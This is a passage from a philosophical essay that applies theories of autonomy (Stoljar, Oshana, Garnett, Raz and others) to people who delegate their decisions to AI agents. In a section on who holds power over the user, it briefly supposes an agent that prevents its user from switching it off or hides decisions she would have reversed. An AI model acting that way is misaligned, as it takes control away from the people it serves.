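Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar is too quick to assume that the women had absorbed these norms. In the 1960s, women had strong economic and social reasons to marry. A woman could know that men wanted proof of her fertility, and act on that knowledge, without sharing their view. One of Luker's interviewees said she had stopped using contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry interprets as a protest against the norms. Similarly, one of the norm-follower's neighbours might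 think the local attitude to AI is nonsense, but delegate because her landlord will not rent to people who don't. The feminist intuition does not apply to her, because she is responding to a norm that other people hold and she does not.

Lee accepts that some of the women may have lacked normative competence but thinks Stoljar's account has an implausible implication about men. Diana Meyers describes a "macho male" who believes that a husband should overpower his wife, beats her and respects himself for it. Like Luker's women, he has absorbed a false norm and cannot see that it is false, so on Stoljar's account he would be just as non-autonomous as they are. Lee thinks the man has more autonomy than the women, partly because he could give up his norm without losing much, whereas a woman who used contraception might damage her reputation and her chances of marriage. This difference is important,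 but it seems to concern how freely each can act. Stoljar could accept it and still say that neither can see that the norm is false.

### Being able to see the reasons

Other philosophers had already connected self-government with the ability to recognise good reasons. In Susan Wolf's example, JoJo, a tyrant's son, wholeheartedly endorses his own cruelty, so he passes Frankfurt's test. Wolf thinks he is not free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. On her view, free agents must be able to recognise what they objectively have reason to do.

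Wolf requires only the ability to recognise good reasons. Someone who can see that cruelty is wrong but is cruel anyway still has this ability. If the norm-follower could recognise a good reason to choose her own knee treatment but underestimated its importance, she would have it too, and would be governing herself despite her mistake.

Paul Benson's early account also requires a form of normative competence, in that free agents must be able to apply the relevant norms, but it does not rely on objective moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant norms are those of the people and institutions an agent is connected with. The norm-follower applies these very well, since she shares her neighbours' standards. To find her lacking, Benson would need other standards, and it is unclear where he could get them. He suggested that members of oppressed groups might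 develop their own by meeting to compare their experiences. A few of the norm-follower's neighbours might begin to do the same if they met to discuss what their AI agents had chosen for them.

Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues against all theories of autonomy that do not require a capacity to respond to genuine reasons, including the theories of Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman and Westlund. He argues, for example, that we think better or worse of people for how they run their lives, which makes sense only if they are responsible for it. He thinks people are responsible in this way only if they can appreciate the reasons that bear on their choices.

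He also argues that formal theories treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Suppose the norm-follower did not know that her agent always chose the operation her insurer preferred. Many theorists would say that her ignorance reduced her autonomy. Now suppose she knows all the facts, but cannot see that having to live with the knee gives her any reason to choose the operation herself. Formal theories imply that this does not reduce her autonomy. Knutzen also thinks that these theories cannot explain why someone's autonomous choice gives other people a reason to respect it. If someone cannot recognise anything worth caring about, it is puzzling that her endorsement should matter so much.

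A defender of formal theories could reply that people disagree much more about values than about facts, so a test of whether someone can recognise values may end up testing whether she agrees with the theorist. This is a good reason to apply such a test cautiously, but it does not show that being blind to a value is harmless.

Knutzen uses Adam and Eve to distinguish strong from weak substantive accounts. A strong account might count them as autonomous only as long as they do not eat the forbidden fruit, whereas a weak one could count them as autonomous whatever they choose, provided they can appreciate the reasons for and against it. So only a strong account could rule out delegation as such. Stoljar later acknowledged that her 2000 paper had conflated the two. In a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper 2014), she still holds that a theory of autonomy must include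 values, but no longer thinks it has to restrict what people can want.

### What would the false norm be?

The norm-follower's neighbours might believe that human judgement is worthless. That belief would be false even if AI agents were better than people at almost everything, because people have long chosen homes, jobs and friends tolerably well without AI. But she doesn't need to believe anything so extreme, and she probably doesn't, since she expects other people to listen when she speaks.

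More likely, they think it is selfish or reckless to choose for oneself, and this can be true. A parent who overrules a more reliable agent about a daughter's medicine is risking someone else's health. The norm is much less plausible for decisions about treating the parent's own knee, and less plausible still for decisions about Saturday evenings. If the parent accepts it as a general rule, that rule is true of some decisions and false of others. Stoljar's account would then seem to imply that the parent is autonomous in delegating decisions about the daughter's medicine but not about weekends.

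It is also unclear whether the norm has to be oppressive as well as false. Stoljar treats oppression as a systematic injustice to a social group, although she leaves open whether it must always involve a group. The norm-follower's neighbours apply their norm to everyone, so it harms no obvious group. There would be an obvious group if they expected women, but not men, to delegate.

But normative competence does not seem to depend on oppression. Suppose a man shares his grandmother's belief that it is wrong to sign a contract on a Friday, and cannot question it. The belief oppresses nobody, but he seems to have a little less control over when he signs contracts. Oppression may explain why a norm is hard to question, since the people who benefit from it have an interest in teaching it. It also makes the loss of control more serious, but that loss seems possible without it.

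A defender of the norm-follower might say that her belief that she ought to let the AI decide is true because the AI decides better. In all six cases, the agent does decide at least about as well as its user, but this makes her belief true only if results matter more than making the choice oneself. People who care about having run their own lives would reject that assumption. We therefore cannot tell from Stoljar's account whether the norm-follower is autonomous until we know how much it matters to decide for oneself, which is a large part of what people disagree about in Ruth's case. Luker's women raise less of a problem, since few philosophers would defend the view that a woman's worth depends on her fertility.

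The truth of the norm could also change while she stayed the same. Suppose her town adopted it when AI agents often made serious medical mistakes, and the agents have since become more reliable than doctors. Her belief about medical decisions might now be true, but if she would have believed it however bad the agents were, she is right only by luck. Whether her belief depends on how good the agents are seems to matter more to whether she governs herself than whether the belief is true.

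Her response to people who reject the norm is one way to tell whether she can see past it. Suppose her cousin chose his own knee operation, recovered a little more slowly than he might have, and is still glad he made the choice himself. If she can understand why he is glad, she can recognise a reason the norm leaves out, even if she keeps following it. If she can only see his choice as reckless, she may lack the competence that Stoljar and Wolf require.

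The self-doubter is a clearer case than the norm-follower, because her belief that her own judgement deserves no weight is false however good her agent is. If she cannot recognise that it is false, she lacks normative competence. The reviewer's belief that her agent decides well, by contrast, is true. No norm leads the drifter or the steered user to delegate, so the feminist intuition does not apply to them.

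### Sour grapes

People's preferences can also adapt to what they are able to get. In Jon Elster's version of the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he does not want them. Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what one cannot have. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning, as when a farm worker moves reluctantly to a city and comes to like it through experience.

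Stoljar finds two explanations in Elster's work for why adaptive preferences are non-autonomous. The first is that an unconscious process produces them, and the second is that the person was not free to do otherwise. Elster writes that if I am free to do something and free not to do it, "my want cannot be shaped by necessity".

By this second test, a delegator with good alternatives does not have an adaptive preference. The reviewer, the drifter and the steered user could all start making their own decisions tomorrow. So could the norm-follower, unless her neighbours would make her suffer for it. The locked-in user liked delegating before she lost the alternative. Her neighbour grew fond of AI agents only after the bank required one, so the neighbour's preference is much closer to being adaptive.

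However, even the reviewer may have no way to be the best judge of her own affairs. Suppose a woman was proud of her household budgets until her agent began to produce better ones, and she now says she never cared about budgeting. She can still draw up a budget, but she cannot get back what she enjoyed about it. If she changed her mind to avoid disappointment, Elster's first account applies to her.

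Martha Nussbaum would probably not be troubled by this. She points out that it is reasonable for short people to give up on professional basketball and for people with weak voices to give up on opera. She is concerned about people who stop wanting what they have a right to, such as Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband and thought of the violence as part of a woman's lot. Nobody has a right to be better at budgeting than a machine, but if a delegator has a right to a say in her own medical treatment and has stopped wanting it because her clinic never asks, Nussbaum's concern would apply.

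Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly, as preferences that are incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that she would not have formed in better conditions. Few of the delegators fit this description, since most of them are doing well. Khader also denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. She discusses women who go hungry so that their male relatives can eat. One elderly Javanese woman remembered learning as a child that women should discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who lacked self-control. Someone with this belief may have thought carefully about her values and act on them consistently.

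In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection, Stoljar replies that careful thought in the present is not enough for autonomy, even on many procedural theories. Those theories also exclude preferences that result from indoctrination or from too little familiarity with other ways of living. But a theorist can't say how much familiarity is enough without a view about what people are entitled to, and the theory is then no longer neutral about values. Stoljar does not think every unconscious adaptation reduces autonomy, and she discusses Donald Bruckner's example of a widow who gradually stops wanting to share her life with her late husband and begins to want to share it with someone new.

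Harriet Baber defends Vasanti's rationality in another way. Vasanti had to choose between a home with a violent husband and life on the street, and she chose the better option. Baber thinks Vasanti never preferred the violence and would have taken a better option if she had been offered one, just as the fox would take the grapes if they came within reach. Stoljar accepts that such women may be rational, but thinks someone can weigh bad options sensibly without being autonomous.

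Baber's remark suggests a test for the norm-follower: would she start choosing for herself if she moved somewhere without the norm? If she would, her preference for delegating probably depended on her old neighbours. If she wouldn't, the test is inconclusive, because people can keep following a norm after they move. Stoljar mentions an American town where many wives became the main earners after a factory closed, yet both spouses still regarded the husband as the head of the household.

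The norm-follower's alternatives may also get worse as other people delegate. Ann Cudd describes how this happens with childcare. If men earn more, it can make sense for each couple to have the mother stay at home, but when many couples do this, employers come to expect less of women and the pay gap persists. Similarly, each patient who leaves the choice of treatment to an agent gives clinics a little less reason to train doctors to explain the options. A child who grew up with such clinics might never want to choose her own treatment because nobody had offered her the chance, and her preference would resemble the fox's more closely than the norm-follower's does.

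### Governing oneself badly

The most common objection to accounts like Stoljar's is that a person who governs herself badly still governs herself, just as a country is no less self-governing for electing a fool. If the norm-follower is wrong about what responsible adults do, that seems to be her own mistake.

Benson replies that people with normative competence can still choose what is unreasonable or wrong, because people do not always use their abilities well. This reply defends Wolf's account and Benson's own early account well. Stoljar's 2000 account is more vulnerable to the objection because it requires true beliefs as well as the ability to reflect.

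Even the weaker requirement is hard to apply, because often the only sign that someone cannot see that a norm is false is that she does not see it. A critic who is sure of his own values could then find a lack of competence wherever people disagreed with him. The norm-follower could say the same about the critic, who may have grown up among people who prize choosing for oneself and may be unable to see that they overrate it. Her response to her cousin's story would be better evidence than the fact that she still delegates.

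### Is the verdict an insult?

Uma Narayan thinks it is wrong to treat women who live under restrictive norms as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", as some theorists do. Her example is the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live largely in seclusion and wear veils in public. The women say that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody is coercing her. By this standard, someone who follows a restrictive norm can still be autonomous.

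Marilyn Friedman adds that a demanding theory will lead people to see more of their neighbours as failures and to respect fewer of them. Khader worries that if autonomy is what protects people from coercion, government officials might feel entitled to coerce those who lack it. She imagines a policy that refuses health care to malnourished women until they stop giving their food away.

Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, argues that calling a theory of autonomy disrespectful cannot show that it is wrong. To show that, critics must identify people whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous even before we know what autonomy is. Otherwise they are assuming that the theory is mistaken about these people. They might point to people who feel in control of their lives, who can reflect and guide themselves, or who are judged non-autonomous because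 they are oppressed. But nobody thinks utilitarianism is disrespectful for implying that some people who consider themselves good are acting immorally, and nobody has accused Frankfurt of insulting the unwilling addict by calling him unfree. Daventry considers several ways in which denying someone's autonomy might fail to give her due consideration or credit, and finds that none is a reason to prefer a neutral theory.

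Stoljar replies that a person can lack autonomy in some respect and still have the abilities that make her an agent, such as planning, comparing her options and controlling herself. Her lack of autonomy also doesn't entitle anyone to coerce her. Even if Jehovah's Witnesses hold their beliefs about blood transfusions because of indoctrination, that would not justify forcing them to change their minds. Khader's imagined policy would also defeat its own purpose, because it would take away some of the autonomy the women still had. Stoljar agrees with her critics that words like "deformed" are misleading, since they draw attention to a fault in the women and away from the conditions they live in.

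These replies seem sufficient to defend the theory. The norm-follower's sister could believe that the delegating was not autonomous and still have no right to cancel the norm-follower's subscription. But the norm-follower would find it hard to defend herself against this verdict in conversation, because a sincere defence of her norm could count as further evidence that she could not see past it.

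### Pursuing independence and losing it

Stoljar's examples involve people who have accepted a bad norm, but someone can also lose independence while trying to gain it. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, calls this thwarted autonomy. One example is Miriam Weeks, a Duke University student who appeared in violent and degrading pornography. She told an interviewer that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and had given her back her agency. Martin thinks that procedural theories have trouble explaining what is wrong, because Weeks had an education and nobody obviously coerced her, and that theories about oppressive norms don't account for her pursuing the right value. On Martin's view, people discover what they want partly by acting on desires that are still vague, and their culture limits the ways they can do so. If a woman wants to feel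 powerful, the ways available to her may also reinforce her subordination.

Martin does not discuss AI, but a delegator could be in a somewhat similar position. Imagine a woman who grew up watching her mother ask her father for money and is determined never to depend on anyone. Advertisements for AI agents show people like her directing a staff of assistants. She signs up, hands over her finances and feels in charge for the first time. Five years later, she cannot dispute a bank charge without asking the agent what to say. Unlike Martin's case, hers need not involve a system of sexist norms. She has also always believed, as the norm-follower has not, that people should run their own lives. Her false belief, if she has one, is that having a staff makes a person independent.

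## Can autonomy be lost when nothing in the delegator's mind is wrong?

The accounts so far mostly base a delegator's autonomy on what goes on in her mind, which makes it hard to distinguish the locked-in user from the reviewer. The two women have the same mind and history, but the locked-in user's bank, employer and clinic require her to use an agent, and her provider can change the agent's goals. Marina Oshana thinks differences like these can make one person autonomous and the other not.

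### Oshana's conditions

Oshana presented her "social-relational" account in a 1998 article and developed it in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006). In the book, Oshana denies that a person governs her life merely because she commands her own motives and is free to do what she wants. Having real power over her life also depends on how other people and institutions stand towards her. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, draws roughly these conditions from the book:

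- The person can understand and evaluate herself, and can reason critically about her ends and how to reach them.
- She acknowledges the important aspects of who she is, although she may feel alienated from some of them.
- She regards herself as worthy of directing her life, and nothing prevents her from reflecting on it effectively.
- She can manage key aspects of her life even if other people or institutions try to coerce her. Oshana calls this regulative control.
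- She has an adequate range of options, at least one of which does not involve giving up her autonomy.
- She is substantively independent.

The conditions about self-understanding and self-worth resemble Christman's and Benson's. But a person can lose regulative control, adequate options or substantive independence without any change in her mind.

To be substantively independent, a person needs enough money and psychological strength to live by her own decisions. She must be able to pursue values that differ from those of people with authority over her, without "risk of reprisal sufficient to deter her". Others must not hold her responsible for their needs and failings unless her role makes this reasonable, as a nurse's role does with patients.

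Substantive independence does not require self-sufficiency. For example, a woman's brother might always have run the family accounts and given her cash only when he approved of what she wanted to buy. If she then has her wages paid into her own account, which an AI agent manages on her instructions, she still does not do the accounts herself. But delegating has made her more substantively independent, because her brother can no longer stop her from buying a train ticket.

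Someone else's power can reduce a person's independence even if nobody uses it. Oshana holds that anyone who could interfere arbitrarily in another person's life already has unwarranted power over him, and that he does not govern himself. Natalie Stoljar illustrates this with young African-American men who live under a policy of arbitrary police searches. Even a man the police have never stopped lacks secure control over his day, because they could stop him tomorrow. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit make a similar claim about freedom, arguing that a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

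### The slave, the housewife, the monk and the prisoner

Oshana argues mainly from cases of people who seem competent and content but, in her view, do not govern themselves. One is a slave who accepts his position. Baumann notes that he may feel no alienation from it and so pass Christman's test. But he cannot resist anyone who wants to direct him against his wishes, and he has nowhere else to go.

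Harriet, a housewife, wants only to be "the angel in the house", the self-sacrificing wife of a Victorian poem. Oshana grants that Harriet has every mental ability that autonomy requires. But Harriet makes none of the important decisions in her marriage, and she has less money and fewer chances to move about or develop her talents than she might otherwise have. Oshana, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says Harriet lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

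Oshana's "Taliban Woman" is a harsher case. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes her as living in Afghanistan under the Taliban before 2001 and embracing a subservient role she thinks the Quran requires. She may not support herself financially, has no legal custody of her children and cannot travel without a male relative. Any show of independence would bring swift punishment. Her approval changes none of these facts, and Oshana thinks her plan of life stays in force only because other people will it. Andrea Westlund disagrees with Oshana's verdict because she thinks a fundamentalist woman can accept subordination autonomously if she is answerable for it.

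Oshana's monk has more power than either woman. He chose the monastery with a clear mind, and once a year he can decide whether to stay. In between, his superiors can compel him to obey, although they may never need to. Oshana concludes that he is only potentially autonomous, because being able to regain his autonomy each year by leaving does not mean he governs himself now.

In the reverse case, a newly freed prisoner has the necessary mental abilities but would like to go back to jail. Oshana still counts him as autonomous, because nobody now runs his day for him. Similarly, the locked-in user would gain some autonomy as soon as her bank reopened its counters and her clinic started answering the telephone, even if she never used either service.

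### Does control require an alternative?

Oshana starts from the idea that autonomous people control their own lives. A critic could accept this but deny that control requires an alternative. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. Sally steers to the right, and her instructor is happy to let her. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself. Her steering turns the car, so she has what they call guidance control, but she lacks regulative control because she could not have made it go left.

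Oshana argues that autonomy requires regulative control because, when we say that people govern themselves, we mean more than that their actions match their preferences. This is true, but guidance control also requires more than a match. If Ruth sits on her phone and it happens to ring the cousin she wanted to talk to, the call matches her preference by accident, whereas Sally's turn was not accidental. So Oshana's argument either assumes that autonomy requires an alternative or relies on our reactions to people like Harriet and the monk. Those reactions vary. Gerald Dworkin, for example, thinks that a monk can hand over his decisions and remain autonomous.

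Delegating to AI makes it harder to be sure that one has even the weaker kind of control. When Harriet decides to bake a cake, she carries out the decision herself. The locked-in user's values affect which contract she gets only through software whose goals her provider can change. If the provider started to favour employers who paid it a commission, her days might go as smoothly as before, but her values would no longer shape them.

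The locked-in user seems to have guidance control as long as the company leaves the agent's goals alone, just as Sally has it while the instructor leaves the wheel alone. But Sally would feel the wheel move, whereas the user might not find out for years that the goals had changed. So even someone who thinks guidance control is enough for autonomy has a reason to ask who can change the agent's goals.

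### Could the delegator stop, and what would it cost her?

Oshana did not write about AI, but her conditions suggest several things to check, most obviously whether the delegator can stop delegating. The reviewer could cancel her subscription, spend a weekend sorting out passwords and draw up next month's budget herself, whereas the locked-in user could not draw her wages, keep her job or see a doctor if she cancelled hers.

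Reprisals matter in Oshana's condition because they deter people. Her bank is not punishing her, so "reprisal" is not quite the right word, but losing one's bank, job and clinic would deter almost anyone. Many real cases would fall between this and being free to leave without penalty. A provider might charge a customer 2,000 dollars to leave, or keep eight years of her medical records. The test is whether this would hold her back if she otherwise wanted to leave. The same fee might then reduce a cleaner's autonomy but not a surgeon's. This is to be expected if autonomy is a kind of power, since money gives people more control over their lives.

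It also matters who can change the agent's aims. The locked-in user cannot manage without an agent and does not control the one she has, but a person can have either problem without the other. One woman's bank and clinic might require her to have an agent, but she runs it on her own computer and only she can change its goals. The requirement may annoy her, but nobody can use the agent to govern her. Another woman can cancel whenever she likes, but her provider can secretly rewrite her agent's goals. She may be in the weaker position, because the right to leave protects her only if she learns that she has a reason to use it.

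To have adequate options, the locked-in user needs at least one way of living in which she keeps control. She could make the decisions herself or use an agent that only she can redirect. Having many providers to choose from is not enough by itself. If six companies sell agents on the same terms, choosing among them is like choosing a husband where the law gives every husband the same power over his wife.

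### Does unused power count?

The reviewer might go three years without reversing any of her agent's decisions, but she still has the power to reverse them. Since Oshana counts power that other people hold over someone and never use, it would be odd to ignore the reviewer's unused power. The same reasoning applies to the drifter, who could stop delegating as easily as the reviewer and so meets the social conditions just as well.

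The monk's case shows that the power to leave is not always enough to preserve autonomy. A delegator with a one-year contract and no way to reverse particular decisions would be in much the same position. The reviewer is better off because she can overrule the agent today, but she has to be able to do so in time. If the agent accepts a six-month contract on Tuesday and she reads the summary on Sunday, she may not be able to undo it, just as a veto on a knee operation is useful only before the surgeon starts.

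She must also be able to use the power to stop in practice. If the reviewer had forgotten how to compare two treatments and could not bear to try, she could still switch the agent off, but she would be unable to make the comparison herself. Oshana's requirement of psychological resources seems to cover this case. A right to cancel in a company's terms of service may therefore be of very little use to some customers.

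On Oshana's account, the self-doubter fails one of the psychological conditions for autonomy because she does not regard herself as worthy of directing her life, even though she could stop delegating whenever she liked. The steered user can also leave, but her provider may have interfered with her ability to reflect. If she discovered the interference and felt alienated from her liking for delegation, that feeling would not count against her autonomy, because Oshana asks only that people acknowledge what they are like.

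The norm-follower resembles Baumann's example of Hanna, who is competitive and does not mind being so, but lives where everyone regards competition as indispensable and cannot realistically leave. Baumann thinks Oshana would count Hanna as non-autonomous because she is not allowed to stop competing. Whether the norm-follower keeps her independence depends on how her neighbours would react if she chose her own knee treatment. She keeps it if they would only disapprove, but probably not if she would lose her friends and her lodgings, however sincerely she agrees with her neighbours.

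### Who has power over the locked-in user?

The reviewer's AI agent makes most of the decisions in her life, but it has little power over her in Oshana's sense, because she can instruct or dismiss it as an owner can an estate manager. That would change if the agent could prevent her from switching it off or hide decisions she would have reversed. Oshana writes about control by persons and institutions, but it is hard to explain why control by a program should matter less.

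In the locked-in user's case, the provider and the institutions that require agents together hold the power. If her bank still took telephone calls, she could leave a provider she came to distrust. If no provider could change her agent's goals, the bank's rule might be no worse than requiring customers to own a telephone. Neither company needs to have planned the result. The bank may have wanted to save money on staff, and the provider may have reserved the right to change the goals to fix faults.

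On Oshana's account, a person can lack autonomy even when no one is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the account to medieval serfs, who lacked autonomy because the structure of feudal society put the routine aspects of their lives under a lord's control. A considerate lord would not have changed this. The locked-in user likewise needs her circumstances to change. She would have more autonomy if a law made banks and clinics offer another way of dealing with them, or if a law banned changing an agent's goals without its user's consent. Further reflection on her own values would not help, since she has already reflected on them at length.

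Suppose the clinic was the last of her institutions to stop taking calls, and it stopped while she was away. Oshana's view seems to imply that she became less autonomous that day, although she noticed nothing and her plans didn't change. This is less strange than it sounds, because a tenant's position also gets worse on the day her landlord gains the right to evict her, even if she doesn't know it yet.

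But it is still odd to judge how someone governs her life from her situation on a single day. Baumann points out that Oshana treats autonomy over time as a sum, so that a person is autonomous over a period if she has the right social position throughout it. Baumann thinks that people lead their lives across changing relationships and that theories of autonomy should take this into account. A month without alternatives while the bank repaired its telephone system would presumably matter much less than ten years without them.

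### Being hard to push around

On Garnett's simpler social view, a person's autonomy depends on how hard it is for others to subject that person to their wills. An autonomous person can still do what other people want. For example, a friend who asks for a lift to the station has not subjected the driver to her will.

Garnett distinguishes two ways of getting someone to do something: changing her options, for example by threatening her, and changing her preferences. Changing her options subjects her to a foreign will only if refusing would be unreasonable for her and she would not endorse the attempt if she knew about it. For changes to her preferences, only the second condition applies. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but he would be if she also planted a desire to buy her book. By this standard, the steered user in version A is subject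 to her provider's will, because she would object if she knew what it had done. In version B she is not, unless earlier manipulation produced her calm acceptance.

A person can also be subject to someone's will even if he isn't trying to control her. Garnett imagines a husband who hardly thinks about his wife but flies into a violent rage when he doesn't get what he wants. Her only reasonable choice is to satisfy him. Similarly, the locked-in user can be subject to her bank's will even if the bank has no interest in her in particular.

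The bank's rule doesn't currently change what the locked-in user does, since she would use an agent anyway. But Garnett thinks that someone who is easy to manipulate lacks autonomy even if, by luck, nobody ever manipulates her. By the same reasoning, the locked-in user is less autonomous than the reviewer, because the rule would stop her if she wanted to leave. She may still be autonomous overall, since Garnett treats autonomy as a threshold that people can reach through different combinations of factors, including legal protection, self-worth, critical reflection and even some kinds of arrogance. She has plenty of self-worth and reflects well, which may partly make up for her lack of alternatives. Oshana leaves less room for this because she treats substantive independence as necessary for autonomy.

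Garnett's definition does not fit AI agents perfectly, because it concerns getting a person to do something, and a provider may not need its customer to do anything. The provider can change the agent's goals, and the agent will move the customer's money while she is asleep. Strictly speaking, she is then not subject to the provider's will, because she has not attempted anything on its behalf. Garnett could count what the agent does in her name as her own action, but he would then have to explain when a program's actions belong to its user. It would be strange if they still did after someone else had secretly changed the program's goals.

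### Having enough options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and adequate options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit who can decide only small things, such as when to sleep or move about. He also imagined a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a desert island. Some of her decisions are momentous, but she has to spend all her time staying alive. Neither has varied enough options.

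The locked-in user may do fairly well by Raz's requirement of adequate options. Through her agent, she can change careers, move to another town or take up the cello. The only option she lacks is conducting her affairs without an agent. Raz's requirement is therefore easier for her to meet than Oshana's, which is that she be able to resist control. The danger that her provider will change the goals is closer to Raz's condition about manipulation, although the provider has not changed them so far.

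The reviewer, however, may do less well on Raz's account than on Oshana's. Raz's ideal is of people who shape their lives "through successive decisions", and she has passed most of those decisions on. She may spend her days much as the man in the pit does, choosing what to have for lunch while important matters are settled elsewhere. Unlike him, she can take those decisions back when she likes, which is a great difference. Raz could also count her continuing choice to delegate as one of the decisions that shape her life. But someone who thinks an autonomous life consists in making choices, not only in being able to make them, will still think hers is not fully autonomous.

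In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall gives a reason to think autonomy can be lost even when nothing in the delegator's mind is wrong. He describes the value of autonomy as "adverbial", meaning that it lies in how a person lays out her life, not in what she gets from it. Two women could end up with the same job and the same friends, yet only one of their lives might have this value. Wall also revises Raz's account to require the best set of options, not merely an adequate one, and sees a tension between autonomy and rapid technological change. AI agents may open up careers that a person could never have organised alone, but also remove the option of ringing the clinic.

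Garnett, by contrast, would say that the animal makes the woman on the island unfree but no less autonomous, because he thinks a rich set of options is part of freedom and not of autonomy. He would also distinguish between residents who depend on agents because a flood destroyed every bank branch in the valley and residents who depend on them because the banks chose to close the branches, since only in the second case is somebody's will keeping them dependent. Raz's test is whether the remaining options are adequate, whatever closed the branches.

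### Does the account impose an egalitarian ideal?

Christman argued in 2004 that Oshana's account contains a political ideal. If nobody who lives under another's authority can be autonomous, then only fairly equal social arrangements allow autonomy. Someone who rejects equality after careful thought, as a devout member of a hierarchical church might, then lacks autonomy by a standard she does not accept. Christman worries that people in subordinate positions could then no longer be heard in politics.

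Philosophers call a theory perfectionist if it treats some ways of living as objectively better than others. Stoljar replied in 2017 that Christman uses the word for two different claims. The first is that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and the second is that the state should promote those things. Oshana's account may involve the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. The account need not involve even the first, because Oshana could say only that *if* we care about autonomy, we also have to care about people's power over one another. Someone who doesn't care about autonomy could accept that.

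Stoljar also turns the argument on Christman, as she does with other procedural theories. To meet his condition that nothing distort people's reflection, a society has to educate girls as well as boys, which some citizens will oppose. This reply is good but limited, since Christman's requirements are considerably lighter. The locked-in user meets them easily because she went to school and knows that other people live differently. She can fail to be autonomous only on an account that also considers circumstances outside her mind, such as her bank.

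People judged to lack autonomy need not be excluded from politics, which would be a serious consequence. Stoljar compares the state to a committee, which can respect its members by listening to their reasons and answering them, even if it decides against some members. The state can likewise listen to and answer a citizen who defends a hierarchical way of life, whether or not a philosopher thinks she is autonomous.

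Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense, but she thinks other considerations can override a commitment to autonomy. She also allows that some people will not regard an autonomous life as part of their well-being. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, likewise accepts the label and argues that the perfectionism is too thin to worry about. This seems fair as long as the account does not require people to have particular desires. On Oshana's view, the locked-in user can keep delegating everything for the rest of her life and be fully autonomous, provided that she could do otherwise and nobody can take over her agent.

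### Does it license interference?

Holroyd (2009), in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, raises a problem for any account that makes social relations part of autonomy, whatever those relations are. One main use of the concept of autonomy is to identify who should be protected from hard paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good even though they are competent and know what they are doing. The reviewer and the locked-in user are equally competent. If only the reviewer is autonomous, it seems that a social worker may cancel the locked-in user's subscription but not the reviewer's. It would be unjust for someone to lose this protection because her bank changed its rules.

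If the reviewer's autonomy consists partly in nobody having power over her, it is also harder to explain what is wrong with interference. The usual explanation is that the social worker fails to respect her autonomy. But a social worker with the authority to interfere has already taken some of that autonomy away, so there is less left to disrespect.

Humphries replies that the account is necessarily anti-paternalistic, because paternalists need the kind of power over others that, on this account, undermines autonomy. A social worker who could cancel the locked-in user's subscription for her own good would be one more person in control of her life. Stoljar's point that a person's lack of autonomy doesn't entitle anyone to coerce her also applies here. Someone who accepts Oshana's account and wants to help should press the bank to give the user an alternative, which she can ignore if she wishes.

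This reply seems to rule out most paternalism, but it does not fully answer Holroyd. An intervention might reduce a person's power briefly and increase it for years afterwards. Officials could force the locked-in user to switch to an agent that no company can alter, and then leave her alone. On this account, that would be a gain in autonomy, yet the user is a competent adult and they ought to ask her. To explain why, Oshana needs a basis other than autonomy for protecting people who lack it. She has disputed whether autonomy should determine who deserves protection. Competence could determine this instead, and both women have it. But "autonomy" would then no longer mean what many philosophers and doctors use it to mean, and Baumann asks whether Oshana is instead describing positive freedom, the power to direct one's own life. Oshana insists that she and her opponents are describing the same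 thing.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, adds that accounts of this kind can recommend actions that reinforce oppression when people apply them in an unjust world. Khader thinks these accounts fail both as a limit on paternalism and as an ideal of character. The ideal might go wrong for the locked-in user, for example. If she wanted as much power over her life as possible and could not change her bank, her best course might be to take a job with her provider and help it lock in other people.

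### Resisters, and everyone else

Diana Meyers objects that some people thrive under bad conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters", who flourish when they have norms to oppose. A locked-in user might organise a campaign against her bank, instruct her agent to send the bank a complaint every morning and enjoy life more than she had in years. It would be strange to say she was not running her own life.

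Oshana can say that the campaigner has local autonomy in her campaigning but lacks global autonomy. This is plausible for a prisoner who writes a novel in his cell, but less so for someone whose resistance takes up most of her life and expresses what she cares about most. Still, the campaigner would probably agree with Oshana, because she is complaining that the bank has taken away some of her control. Meyers's example shows that people can do a great deal with little power, but they may still have too little of it.

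A final worry is that this theory would count hardly anyone as autonomous. Employers can already dismiss people, landlords can raise the rent, and few adults could manage without a bank account. Humphries accepts that many of us lack autonomy in ways that may surprise us, and argues that this is a problem with the world, not the theory. This is reasonable for a worker who dare not contradict her boss, but harder to accept for everyone who relies on an electricity company. A standard that almost nobody meets does not help us distinguish a user locked into AI from someone who lived before it existed.

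The account is more useful if it allows for degrees. An electricity company can cut off a customer's supply, but it cannot choose her job or her friends. Her landlord has power over her home and her employer has power over her income, but each may check the other's power, since a woman with a good salary can move house. The locked-in user's provider could affect her work, money, health and friendships all at once by changing the goals of a single program. She could therefore have much less autonomy than an ordinary tenant or employee, even if none of them has as much as Oshana thinks a person should.

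## Is following an AI's decisions a way of being ruled by someone else?

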